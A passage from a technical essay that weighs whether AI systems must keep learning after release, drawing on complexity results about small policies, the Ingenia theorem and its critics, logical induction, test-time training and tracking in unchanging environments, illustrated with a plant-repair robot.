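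The plant's owner faces less risk, because bearings don't wear out in ways chosen to exploit the robot's weaknesses. The risk depends on how often the plant enters states missing from the training data, and the designers can reduce that by deliberately sampling rare combinations of failures. If saboteurs could buy the same robot and experiment on it, the Go results would be a better guide to the risk.

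## Whether a good policy can be small

Designers can move the work of planning into training only if the resulting policy fits into the robot. Finding a policy and storing it are separate problems, and the hardness results so far are about finding one. A problem can be extremely hard to solve and still have a tiny answer. Liberatore gives the example of the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, but the answer for any one program is a single bit.

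If good repair policies were always small, the designers could search for one before release, however much computation that took, and the frozen robot would have nothing left to learn about running that plant. But if some good policies are too large to store, amortization can fail even for designers with unlimited computing power.

### Regular plants and short rules

Most possible policies cannot be stored in a file much smaller than the robot's 825-gigabyte table for 40 components. With 41 possible actions in each of 1.1 trillion states, there are 41 to the power of 1.1 trillion policies, and files of k bits can represent at most 2ᵏ of them. Nearly every policy therefore needs a file of more than 730 gigabytes.

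A policy compresses well only if its actions follow a pattern, and that pattern has to come from how the plant works. Suppose a power cut has stopped some of a plant's 100 components, and a robot has to restart them. The components earn different amounts when they work, none affects any other, and each keeps working once restarted. The best policy is to restart whichever stopped component earns the most, so the robot has to store only a ranking of the components, which takes up 88 bytes.

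*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies problems whose states fall into regions, each with one best action. A robot can store the boundaries between the regions and one action for each region. If a bearing's wear runs from 0 to 1,000,000 and the best policy is to replace it above a certain level, one number can replace a table with a million rows. Under the paper's assumptions, describing the boundaries takes about as much information as describing the whole policy.

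A policy can also be short without having large regions. For example, the rule "repair component 1 if the number of failed components is odd, and component 2 if it is even" fits in a sentence, but any single failure changes the action, so no two neighbouring states belong to the same region.

Simple dynamics don't guarantee a simple policy. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a problem with a single continuous state variable and dynamics made up of a few straight-line pieces. Its best policy has exponentially many pieces, and any neural network of polynomial size earns less than the maximum reward. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds planning problems out of 3-SAT. Simple circuits with a fixed number of layers can represent the dynamics of these problems, but representing the best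 policy is NP-complete.

### Short descriptions that are slow to use

The best policy for the plant has a short description if running time is ignored. A few pages of code for solving the Bellman equation, together with the plant's 320 probabilities, determine the best action in all 1.1 trillion states. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, however long the program takes. By that measure, any plant with a short description has a best policy with a short description. But a robot that stored its policy in this form would have to solve the whole planning problem before its first repair, so it needs a policy that is fast to run as well as small.

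Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes running time into account. Among all the models M that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that gives the shortest total description of some data X:

$$M^* = \arg\min_{M \text{ runs in time } T} \Big\{ |M| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{M(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

Here |M| is the length of the model in bits, and M(X) is the probability the model assigns to the data X. The length of the chosen model is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

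AlphaZero shows why the time limit matters. The rules of chess and the training procedure have short descriptions, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, although its weights fill megabytes. Anyone could in principle delete the weights and regenerate them from the short description, but this would take thousands of hours on specialized chips. A program that has to move within seconds must therefore store the weights.

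Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next condition depends on its own present condition and those of its two neighbours. It resembles the plant's ring with the element of chance removed. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict it after 48 steps. All the rules they tested have equally short descriptions, but the results differed greatly:

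- Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to store.
- Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, they made no progress.
- Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving as they received more computing power, and they stored much more structure.

A plant like rule 30 doesn't need a large policy, because a robot with limited computing power can't use the extra memory. Suppose a saboteur uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret seed into a long sequence that looks random, to choose which components fail. The perfect policy is small and fast, because it can use the 32-byte seed to schedule every repair in advance. But if the generator is secure, a robot without the seed can't find that policy and can do no better than treat the failures as random.

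Plants like rule 54 increase the demand for storage, because larger models can use more of their structure. These experiments measured prediction, however, and a robot may not need to predict everything to choose good repairs. Finzi and colleagues also prove only that, if secure cryptography is possible, epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. That bound allows for far less structure than they find in some natural data.

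### A bet on a random formula

For some problems, no optimal policy is both small and fast, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, proved this with a game of chance. In terms of a plant with n valves, it works like this:

1. The robot draws statements at random, such as "valve A is open" or "valve C is shut". Every three draws make up one condition, which holds if at least one of the three statements is true. With 100 valves there are 24 million draws, enough to spell out any formula of this kind.
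2. The robot bets that some setting of the valves satisfies the whole formula, or that none does.
3. Coin tosses set every valve.
4. A bet on "no solution" pays 2 whatever happens. A bet on "solution" pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the coin tosses have satisfied the formula and 1 if they haven't.

The three-valve formula that illustrated Cooper's proof had two solutions among eight settings. A bet on "solution" would yield 16 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 4.75, which is more than the 2 from the alternative bet. The average would still exceed 2 if the formula had only one solution, but would be 1 if it had none. The best policy therefore bets correctly on every formula.

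The rules of this game depend on the number of valves but not on any particular formula, so a single policy has to handle every formula with 100 valves. Anyone with a small, fast version of that policy could use it to solve satisfiability by presenting a formula as if the robot had just drawn it and seeing which bet the policy made.

Complexity theorists call stored help of this kind advice. A problem is in the class P/poly if a polynomial-time program can solve it given an advice string whose length is polynomial in the length of the input. The same string has to work for all inputs of that length. For example, with the values 2, 3, 5 and 7 as advice, a standard quick test can tell whether each odd number from 9 up to 3.2 billion is prime. Equivalently, P/poly contains the problems that have a small circuit, a network of simple logical operations, for each input length.

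P/poly places no limit on how long it takes to compute the advice, so it is a good model of a frozen system whose developers had unlimited compute for training. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, describe such computations as having two main parts. A generator, which knows only the length of the input, produces the advice, and a decoder applies it to the actual input. The generator corresponds to training and the decoder to deployment.

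If every planning problem like Liberatore's had a small, fast optimal policy, then every problem in NP would be in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The hierarchy is a series of problem classes that starts with NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether there is an x with some easily checked property. One level up, the problem can be to decide whether there is an x that works against every y, and each further level adds another such alternation. The collapse would put problems from every level in the second, and Hirsch and Volkovich prove that they would all be in an even smaller class. Most theorists find such a collapse very hard to believe, but nobody has ruled it out.

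Liberatore gives a second proof that doesn't use advice. Calculating a given policy's reward is essentially a counting problem. If good policies were always small, a computer that could guess answers could guess a policy and then count its reward. This method would solve every problem in PSPACE, which theorists also doubt is possible.

These proofs concern exactly optimal policies, but in this game a policy that can be described in one short sentence is nearly optimal. A random formula with this many conditions almost never has a solution. With three valves, the formula has 216 conditions, and a robot that always bets "no solution" earns 2. The best possible policy earns less than a hundred-billionth more.

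### A game in which small policies do badly

In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, that some planning problems have no small policy that is even roughly good. The proof uses Arthur–Merlin games, in which Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, tries to convince Arthur that a claim is true. Arthur can do only quick calculations, but he can toss coins to choose questions that Merlin can't predict.

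Merlin might claim that three colours are enough to colour a map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. Arthur picks a border at random, asks for the colours on either side, and checks that they differ and agree with Merlin's earlier answers. In a full game of this kind, Merlin can always convince Arthur of a true claim, but Arthur rejects a false one with overwhelming probability, whatever Merlin replies. Merlin could write down even a hard-to-find colouring in two bits per country. But in the early 1990s, theorists proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a game, including problems for which nobody knows a short summary of Merlin's replies.

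Allender and colleagues turn the game into a planning problem. A state is the complete contents of Arthur's memory, with one component for each bit. The robot plays Merlin and has two actions, sending a 0 or a 1. Arthur's coin tosses provide the randomness, and the robot earns a reward only if Arthur accepts. Each bit of Arthur's memory depends on only a few bits from the previous step, so the problem has the same compact form as the plant.

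Suppose a small circuit could earn 1 per cent of the maximum in this problem, whatever the claim. Anyone could then check a claim without Merlin:

1. Simulate Arthur, and let the circuit supply the replies.
2. Play the game 500 times.
3. Accept the claim if Arthur accepts it in any of the games.

If the claim is true, each game has at least a 1 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one of the 500 succeeds is over 99 per cent. If the claim is false, Arthur will almost certainly reject it in every game, provided his chance of error in a single game is small enough. The circuit would therefore serve as advice for solving a PSPACE problem. If PSPACE contains a problem outside P/poly, as most theorists believe, then some sizes of the game have no such circuit.

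The theorem covers a fixed family of planning problems, one for each size n. For any polynomial limit on circuit size and any polynomial factor by which a policy may fall short of the optimum, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit within the limit computes a policy within that factor. Allender and colleagues point out that, under the same assumption, the family can be chosen so that small policies do badly on a non-negligible fraction of the states.

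### How strong these results are

All of these theorems rest on unproved assumptions:

| What the theorem rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A small, fast, optimal policy for every problem (Liberatore) | Some problem in NP is outside P/poly |
| The same, by guessing and counting (Liberatore) | Guessing and counting can't solve every problem in PSPACE |
| Small policies within a polynomial factor of the optimum (Allender and colleagues) | Some problem in PSPACE is outside P/poly |
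| Small policies within an exponential factor of the optimum (Allender and colleagues) | A slightly stronger assumption |

The third assumption is weaker than the first, because PSPACE includes NP. So Allender and colleagues prove a stronger result than Liberatore's first theorem from a weaker assumption.

A proof of the first assumption would also prove P ≠ NP, and it seems a long way off. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the length of the input. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP did establish a limit of this type, but only for circuits that add and multiply. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes a circuit of size at least exponential in (log n)^(4/3), which is more than polynomial but less than exponential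 in n. That limit applies however long someone spends designing the circuit.

Liberatore's type of problem also requires some assumption of this kind. Liberatore proves that if P = PSPACE, every compactly described problem with a limited number of steps has a small optimal policy, although the policy may have to depend on the whole history. A proof without such an assumption that optimal policies for these problems must sometimes be large would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE.

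The theorems also don't establish how large the policies have to be. Liberatore's 2002 paper says they need exponential space, but the proof shows only that no polynomial amount is enough. A policy of n^(log₂ n) bits also eventually exceeds every polynomial, but for n = 100 it takes about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a disk.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, which preserves many of ETH's estimates of difficulty with slightly smaller exponents. Both hypotheses set lower bounds on running time, so neither directly limits how small a policy can be when someone has had unlimited time to prepare it.

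As with the earlier hardness results, nobody has shown that real plants resemble the hard cases. A plant with a huge number of states doesn't necessarily need a huge policy. The grandmaster-level chess network is a small policy, and it does very well in a game with an astronomical number of positions.

### What to do when the policy doesn't fit

Liberatore names two options for a robot that has no small optimal policy. It can use a small policy that isn't optimal, or it can work out only its next action, carry it out, observe the result and plan again. The second option lets a frozen robot use computing time in place of storage. If the number of steps is limited, a planner can find the best next action with modest memory, though it may take exponential time.

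If the owner chooses a small policy, the designers can look for the best one that fits in the available memory. Liberatore shows that this is slightly easier than planning with no size limit, though still intractable in general. Under another unproved assumption, some problems have small policies whose values no small circuit can represent. On those problems, a robot that stores the values of states may run out of memory when one that stores actions would not.

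Continued learning doesn't remove the limit on storage. At any moment, a learning robot has weights and notes in its memory and a program that uses them to choose an action. If the memory is small and the program is fast, together they are a small policy. The theorems allow advice that took any amount of work to produce, including a century of practice in the plant. So if no small policy is good across all the states, the robot will never learn one.

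A learning robot can replace the contents of its memory. Suppose only 30 of the 100 components are in use each season. A full table for those 30 takes 671 megabytes, and the robot could overwrite it with a table for the next 30 when the season changes. If the plant only uses twelve such sets, the owner can store all twelve tables in about 8 gigabytes and freeze the robot. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 components from 100, so if any of them might come up, no disk can hold a separate table for each. The robot then has to produce each new table when it needs it, either by planning from its description of the plant, which a frozen robot can also do, or by learning from experience.

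## Whether learning during use can do what planning cannot

Step 3 of the argument from intractability is that a suboptimal system does better if it keeps learning. This is true of a robot whose designers left out some facts about its plant. But intractability is about computation, so a fair test of step 3 needs a robot with no facts left to discover. Suppose the designers know all 320 of the plant's probabilities, and the plant never changes. Any improvement the robot makes over ten years of work then comes from computation alone.

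### A learner is also an algorithm

A learning robot runs a program, so the hardness results apply to it just as they apply to a planner:

1. Suppose some learning robot arrives at the best policy on every plant in a hard family. The number of hours it needs grows only as a polynomial in the number of components, and so does the computing it does in each hour.
2. The designers have a full description of the plant, so they can simulate it. Each simulated hour takes one random draw per component.
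3. Before release, they can run the learning program on the simulated plant for as many simulated hours as it needs, and copy the policy it arrives at.
4. This procedure is a planner that takes polynomial time. But no polynomial-time planner solves every plant in the family, so no such learning robot can exist.

Because the simulation uses random draws, the conclusion also needs the assumption that randomness doesn't make these problems easy, which most theorists accept.

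A computer can simulate ten years of the plant's operation in less than a second, because 87,600 hours with 40 components requires only about 3.5 million random draws. If the learning program needs a minute of computing for each hour of plant time, the designers can give it ten years of practice in 61 days.

A robot that keeps learning gets more computing time in total, but this may not help much. If the designers used 1,000 servers for a year, a robot learning on one server for the next thirty years adds 3 per cent. If 500 robots each did this, the total would be 16 times the original. For a method whose computing time doubles with every extra component, that is enough to handle four more components.

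This objection doesn't refute step 3, which claims only that learning brings some improvement. A robot could get better every year without ever becoming optimal. But the objection does mean that learning has no special advantage on intractable problems. If the designers have an accurate simulator, the robot could learn anything from the simulator before release that it could learn from it afterward, with the same amount of computing.

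### The Ingenia theorem

Some researchers go further and hold that learning is itself intractable. The best-known argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do in various situations. The engineer can collect perfect examples and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

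$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here s is a situation described in up to n bits, and D is the distribution that the examples come from. B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and situations of 100 bits, a margin of 1/n² means the program would need to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time. The method can also fail on some attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

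Even this is intractable, according to the paper's Ingenia theorem. The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that each consist of a string of bits x and a single bit y, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no program of that size predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable under standard assumptions. A fast method for the engineer's task would solve it:

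1. Give the method the examples, as if each x were a situation and each y a person's response.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may seem human but gets exponentially many situations wrong. They also conclude that companies are wrong to call human-level AI inevitable. They grant that it is possible in principle, and they draw no conclusion about learning after deployment.

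If the theorem did hold for human behaviour, it would weaken the argument from intractability, because the theorem covers every learning method that finishes in a realistic time, including one that keeps running after release. An AI that couldn't learn to act sensibly before release therefore couldn't learn to do so afterwards from more examples of the same kind.

### What the theorem leaves out

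Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account of the proof, but for any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time in the proof itself. A method could learn well from human examples and still fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction fails. If the method has to succeed on every such distribution, the proof can go through, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

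To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof doesn't depend on any property of human behaviour, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The proof would even show that no program can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

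A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, are easy to train on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy regards this as an obstacle to any future proof, not as an error in the existing one. Another possible repair is to use a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable, such as encrypting messages with a secret key, but such a proof would show little about human-like AI because nobody expects to learn a secret key by watching its owner.

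Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution D isn't wholly arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. This rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. In the same year, members of the original group restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* and added that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI, but they didn't address Guerzhoy's objection.

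Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that a physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is a good reason to doubt the broader claim that no feasible process can produce human-level abilities, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour.

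Guerzhoy's main objection to the Ingenia theorem seems right, and it also applies to the argument from intractability. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, even though formulas with at most two variables per condition are easy to solve. Anyone who rejects the theorem because human behaviour may not be a worst case should be equally careful with the planning theorems behind step 1, which also concern the worst case.

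### Keeping what a search finds

The best case for step 3 is that a robot doesn't have to repeat its searches if it keeps their results. This doesn't require learning to overcome any theorem.

How much a robot saves by keeping its results depends on how often situations recur. Suppose it faces M equally likely situations and makes N decisions. If it stores each answer, the average number of searches it needs is

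$$M\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{N}\right]$$

A robot that decides once an hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. At ten minutes of server time per search, it uses 1,460 server-hours a year if it stores nothing. If it stores its answers, it saves this much in the first year:

| Equally likely situations (M) | Searches avoided | Server-hours saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8,560 | 1,427 | 98% |
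| 10,000 | 2,924 | 487 | 33% |
| 1 million | 38 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 1.1 trillion | almost certainly none | 0 | 0% |

Most real plants probably have a few common failures and many rare ones, so stored answers would cover the common ones and seldom help with the rest. Sharing answers between robots helps with rarer situations. If 500 robots pool their answers and face a million equally likely situations, they avoid 77 per cent of their searches in the first year.

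A saved result can save far more work when it solves part of a larger problem. Suppose a restart takes 20 steps with two options at each, and the robot finds out only at the end whether it chose correctly. An exhaustive search has to consider 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. If the robot has already found the first ten steps while dealing with a smaller failure, it needs to consider only 2¹⁰ ways of finishing, or 1,024. Mathematicians save work in the same way when they use an old theorem in a new proof. The saving is exponential, but the robot gets it only when the new problem contains the old one.

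The designers could have computed these answers before release if they had known which ones the robot would need. This takes 33 server-hours for 200 situations and about 1,667 for 10,000, which is slightly more than the robot would use in a year if it stored nothing. Learning on the job saves work when there are too many possible situations to prepare for and nobody can tell which will come up. A general assistant faces this problem more than a plant robot does, because its users can ask it anything. So even this case for learning depends partly on the designers not knowing which problems people will bring.

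### Learning from computation alone

Standard probability theory does not allow for a reasoner who becomes better informed just by thinking, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. A robot that knew the plant's 320 probabilities would already have to know the exact risk of an overflow, however long the risk took to calculate.

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm without this requirement. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising these probabilities. One statement might be that a program that takes a year to run will output an even number. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if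 it is false. A probability of 50 per cent means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it.

Suppose the reasoner faces an endless series of planning problems, each harder than the last. In 90 per cent of them, the best first move is to repair component 7, and no quick calculation shows which ones are the exceptions. If the reasoner kept pricing "component 7 comes first" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share for every problem and make an average of 40 cents on each, so the trader's total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 90 cents, and it can do so long before the reasoner has time to solve the problems it is pricing.

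Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so a market that paid out only on proofs would be pricing provability rather than truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the framework avoids this by considering "worlds", ways of marking statements true or false that respect basic logic. This gives unprovable statements sensible prices too, and the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $1.

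Logical induction formalizes the computational case for learning. A reasoner that receives no new facts about the world can still keep improving, because there is always more to compute. But the criterion only rules out unlimited profits for traders who bet against the reasoner's probabilities, so a trader might profit for centuries before those probabilities adjust. The algorithm also stays the same while its probabilities change, so a frozen system could run it and keep the probabilities in its notes.

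### Training on a single problem

Some systems go further and change their weights while they work on one hard problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on variations of the contest problems while trying to solve them. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply a similar idea to open problems in mathematics, programming and biology. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses an open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-120b:

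1. The model writes 512 attempted solutions, and a computer scores each one.
2. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the highest-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.
3. The model makes its next 512 attempts, starting from promising earlier ones.

The model makes 25,600 attempts over 50 rounds, at a cost of about $500, or two cents each. The researchers compared the best of these with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model with frozen weights. The table shows some of their results. A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics chip, and the kernel problems come from programming competitions.

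| Problem | Better if | Frozen weights | Updated weights | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380927 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50973 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9015 |
| TriMul kernel, H100 chip (microseconds) | lower | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
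| MLA-Decode kernel, one MI300X chip (microseconds) | lower | 2,286 | 1,669 | 1,654 |

Updating the weights improved results on all five, by more than fourfold on the TriMul kernel. The method didn't set a record every time. Its kernel for MLA-Decode was no faster than the best human one, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches with frozen models, had already reached 0.9610 on the second inequality. On another problem, packing circles into a square, TTT-Discover only matched the best known solutions.

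The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of updating the weights. The frozen model started each attempt from scratch, while TTT-Discover could build on its earlier attempts. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, does build on earlier attempts with frozen weights. With the same model and number of attempts, it did better on both inequalities than starting from scratch did, and worse on the Erdős problem. But its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room before the model had finished answering, so it wasn't a fair test of frozen search either.

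This kind of learning doesn't have to last. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, but the discoverer of a new solution needs only one success, so TTT-Discover maximizes

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where R is an attempt's reward and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one set of weights always earns 0.6, and another earns 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.1. With β = 10, however, the first scores 6 and the second 7.7, so the training favours the weights that usually fail. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the final solution is the product and the trained model is only a means to it. A developer can therefore save the solution and restore the original weights before the next problem. The model would behave in untested ways while it worked on a problem, but these changes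 wouldn't accumulate.

A model that concentrates on its best attempts so far may also stop exploring approaches that look poor at first but would have succeeded later. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for curiosity. A second network predicts how the model's internal state will change with each word or symbol it writes, and the model receives a bonus for an unlikely choice when that prediction is unusually poor. Averaged over three runs, this did better than the same training without the bonus on five of six mathematical tasks, by up to 18.3 per cent, and matched the best reported result on the sixth. Both versions update their weights, so the result is evidence about how to learn during use, not about whether a system has to.

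### Whether notes or the next release would do

Once a solution has been found, it can be used without the model's updated weights. TTT-Discover's answer to the Erdős problem is a function with 600 steps, which fits in a small file, and the kernels it found are ordinary programs. Some of these results transferred without further learning. The researchers timed the TriMul kernels only on H100 chips during training, but on A100 chips the best one ran in less than half the time of the best human entry.

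It is less clear whether notes can capture the skill the model gained. In this case, much of it seems easy to put into words. The competition's organizers explained in a few sentences why the kernel was fast: it combines small operations so that the chip moves less data, stores numbers at lower precision, and leaves the large multiplications to an existing library. A frozen model could read that advice before writing its next kernel. Tablan and colleagues' bank-service agent improved with similar notes, though mostly on tasks it had seen before.

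Yuksekgonul and colleagues doubt that prompts are enough, comparing a frozen model to a student who can never internalize the new ideas behind an assignment. A record of thousands of attempts may not fit into the model's input, as OpenEvolve's overlong prompts show. Updating the weights may also teach a model things that nobody knows how to write down. These are good reasons to expect weight updates to keep some advantage on very hard problems, but TTT-Discover gains that advantage by training on one problem at a time, so the updates don't need to last.

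For lasting skills, a developer can collect the results and build them into the next release. Suppose the plant robot stores nothing itself, but every three months the manufacturer gathers its search results, tests them and installs them. With 200 equally likely situations, the robot has to search for each of its 2,190 decisions in the first quarter, and by the end of the quarter the manufacturer will almost certainly have every answer. The robot avoids 75 per cent of its searches in the first year, compared with 98 per cent if it stored each answer immediately. Over ten years, the figures are 97.5 and 99.8 per cent. With 10,000 situations, the ten-year figures are 87 and 89 per cent.

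In a plant that never changes, waiting for a tested release therefore does little harm in the long run. The delay would matter much more if a failure happened fifty times in one month and then never again.

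## Agents with too little capacity for their world

The best formal case for continued learning in an unchanging world starts with an agent that is too small to store everything useful at once, so it should store what is useful now. If fifty similar failures occur in a plant in March, a robot there gains by devoting its memory to them that month. By April it may have a better use for that memory, even if the plant's rules have not changed.

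Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) holds that in a world too large for an agent to represent, no fixed policy that fits inside the agent is good everywhere. The agent does better by constantly adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current situation, which researchers call tracking. The opposing view is that many tasks have a solution simple enough for a large network to store, so an agent can find it, keep it and stop learning. Both kinds of task exist, but the two sides disagree about which is typical.

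Neither view depends on a hardness theorem. Even if P equalled PSPACE, a robot with room for one repair table couldn't hold two.

### Black and white cells

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) gives three results in which tracking helps even though the world does not change, contrary to a common view. The first comes from the Black and White problem, which Koop's *Investigating Experience* (2008) describes in detail under another name.

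Twenty cells form a ring. Ten neighbouring cells are black and the other ten are white. At each step the agent either looks at the colour of its cell or moves at random to one of the two neighbouring cells. Its task is to predict the probability y that it will see black when it looks. It stores a single number, the weight w, and after each look it updates that weight:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s - y)$$

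Here s is 1 if the cell was black and 0 if it was white, and α is the step size, which controls how much one look changes the weight. The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural log of the probability the agent gave to the colour it then saw.

A converging agent gradually shrinks α and settles on the best single weight. The agent spends half its time in each region, so that weight is 0, the prediction is always ½, and the average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69.

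A tracker keeps α large. Suppose α is 4 and the weight starts at 0. One look at a black cell raises the weight to 2 and the prediction to 0.88, and a second raises the prediction to 0.92. If the third look shows white, the prediction drops to 0.23. The tracker has a large loss on that third look, but then it correctly predicts most of the white cells that follow.

When the agent looked on half of its steps, the best tracker's average penalty was 0.24, the same as for an agent that gave the right colour a probability of 0.79 every time. The step size has to suit the problem. A tracker with a tiny step size behaved like the converging agent, and one with a very large step size did worse, because a run of black cells pushed the weight so high that the agent still gave black a high probability many looks after it had entered the white region. Koop also tested a method that adjusts the step size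 automatically, and the step size settled between 4.7 and 4.9, within the best range.

This problem has twenty states and two colours, so no hardness theorem applies. The tracker performs better because the agent has only one weight and sees only one colour at a time.

### A fixed rule with one bit of memory

However, the converging agent is unusual in having no memory apart from its weight, so it cannot respond to anything it sees once the weight settles. The tracker's weight is both a setting and a memory of recent colours.

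A designer could separate the two jobs. Let the agent store the last colour it saw, which takes one bit, and follow a rule that never changes: predict that colour again with a fixed probability. If the agent looks on half of its steps, two looks in a row show the same colour 94.2 per cent of the time, so the rule gives the last colour a probability of 0.942. The corresponding figures are 98.0 per cent if it looks on four-fifths of its steps and 86.7 per cent if it looks on one-fifth. The average penalties are:

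| Share of steps on which the agent looks | Best single prediction | Best tracker | Fixed rule with one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The fixed rule does at least as well as the tracker in every row. Koop found that when looks are rare, the tracker improves if its weight fades towards zero between looks, since older observations are less informative about the present. A fixed rule can use the same fact by also counting the steps since the last look, which lowers its penalty in the bottom row to about 0.35.

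So the Black and White problem shows that an agent with limited capacity needs to respond to the recent past, but not that it has to keep changing its weights. The one-bit agent is a fixed program that adapts, like the plant robot that keeps a record of its last hundred repairs.

### Go on a five-by-five board

In their second result, Sutton and colleagues compared two programs that played Go on a small board. Both estimated the chance of winning by adding up weights for local patterns of stones and converting the total into a probability. The converging program played 250,000 games against itself and then froze its weights. The tracker began each game with random weights. Before every move, it adjusted its weights by playing 10,000 games against itself from the current position.

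A black stone in the centre is usually valuable, so a program that evaluates only single points tends to play there. Koop gives a position in which the central move loses and a move near the corner, usually a poor one, saves Black's stones and wins. The converging program chooses the centre because its weights are averages over all games, while the tracker finds the winning move because its weights apply only to this game.

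The two programs played 200 games with each set of patterns:

| Largest pattern | Number of patterns | Tracker's wins | Tracker's computing time per game | Converging program's training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 minutes | 22.2 minutes |

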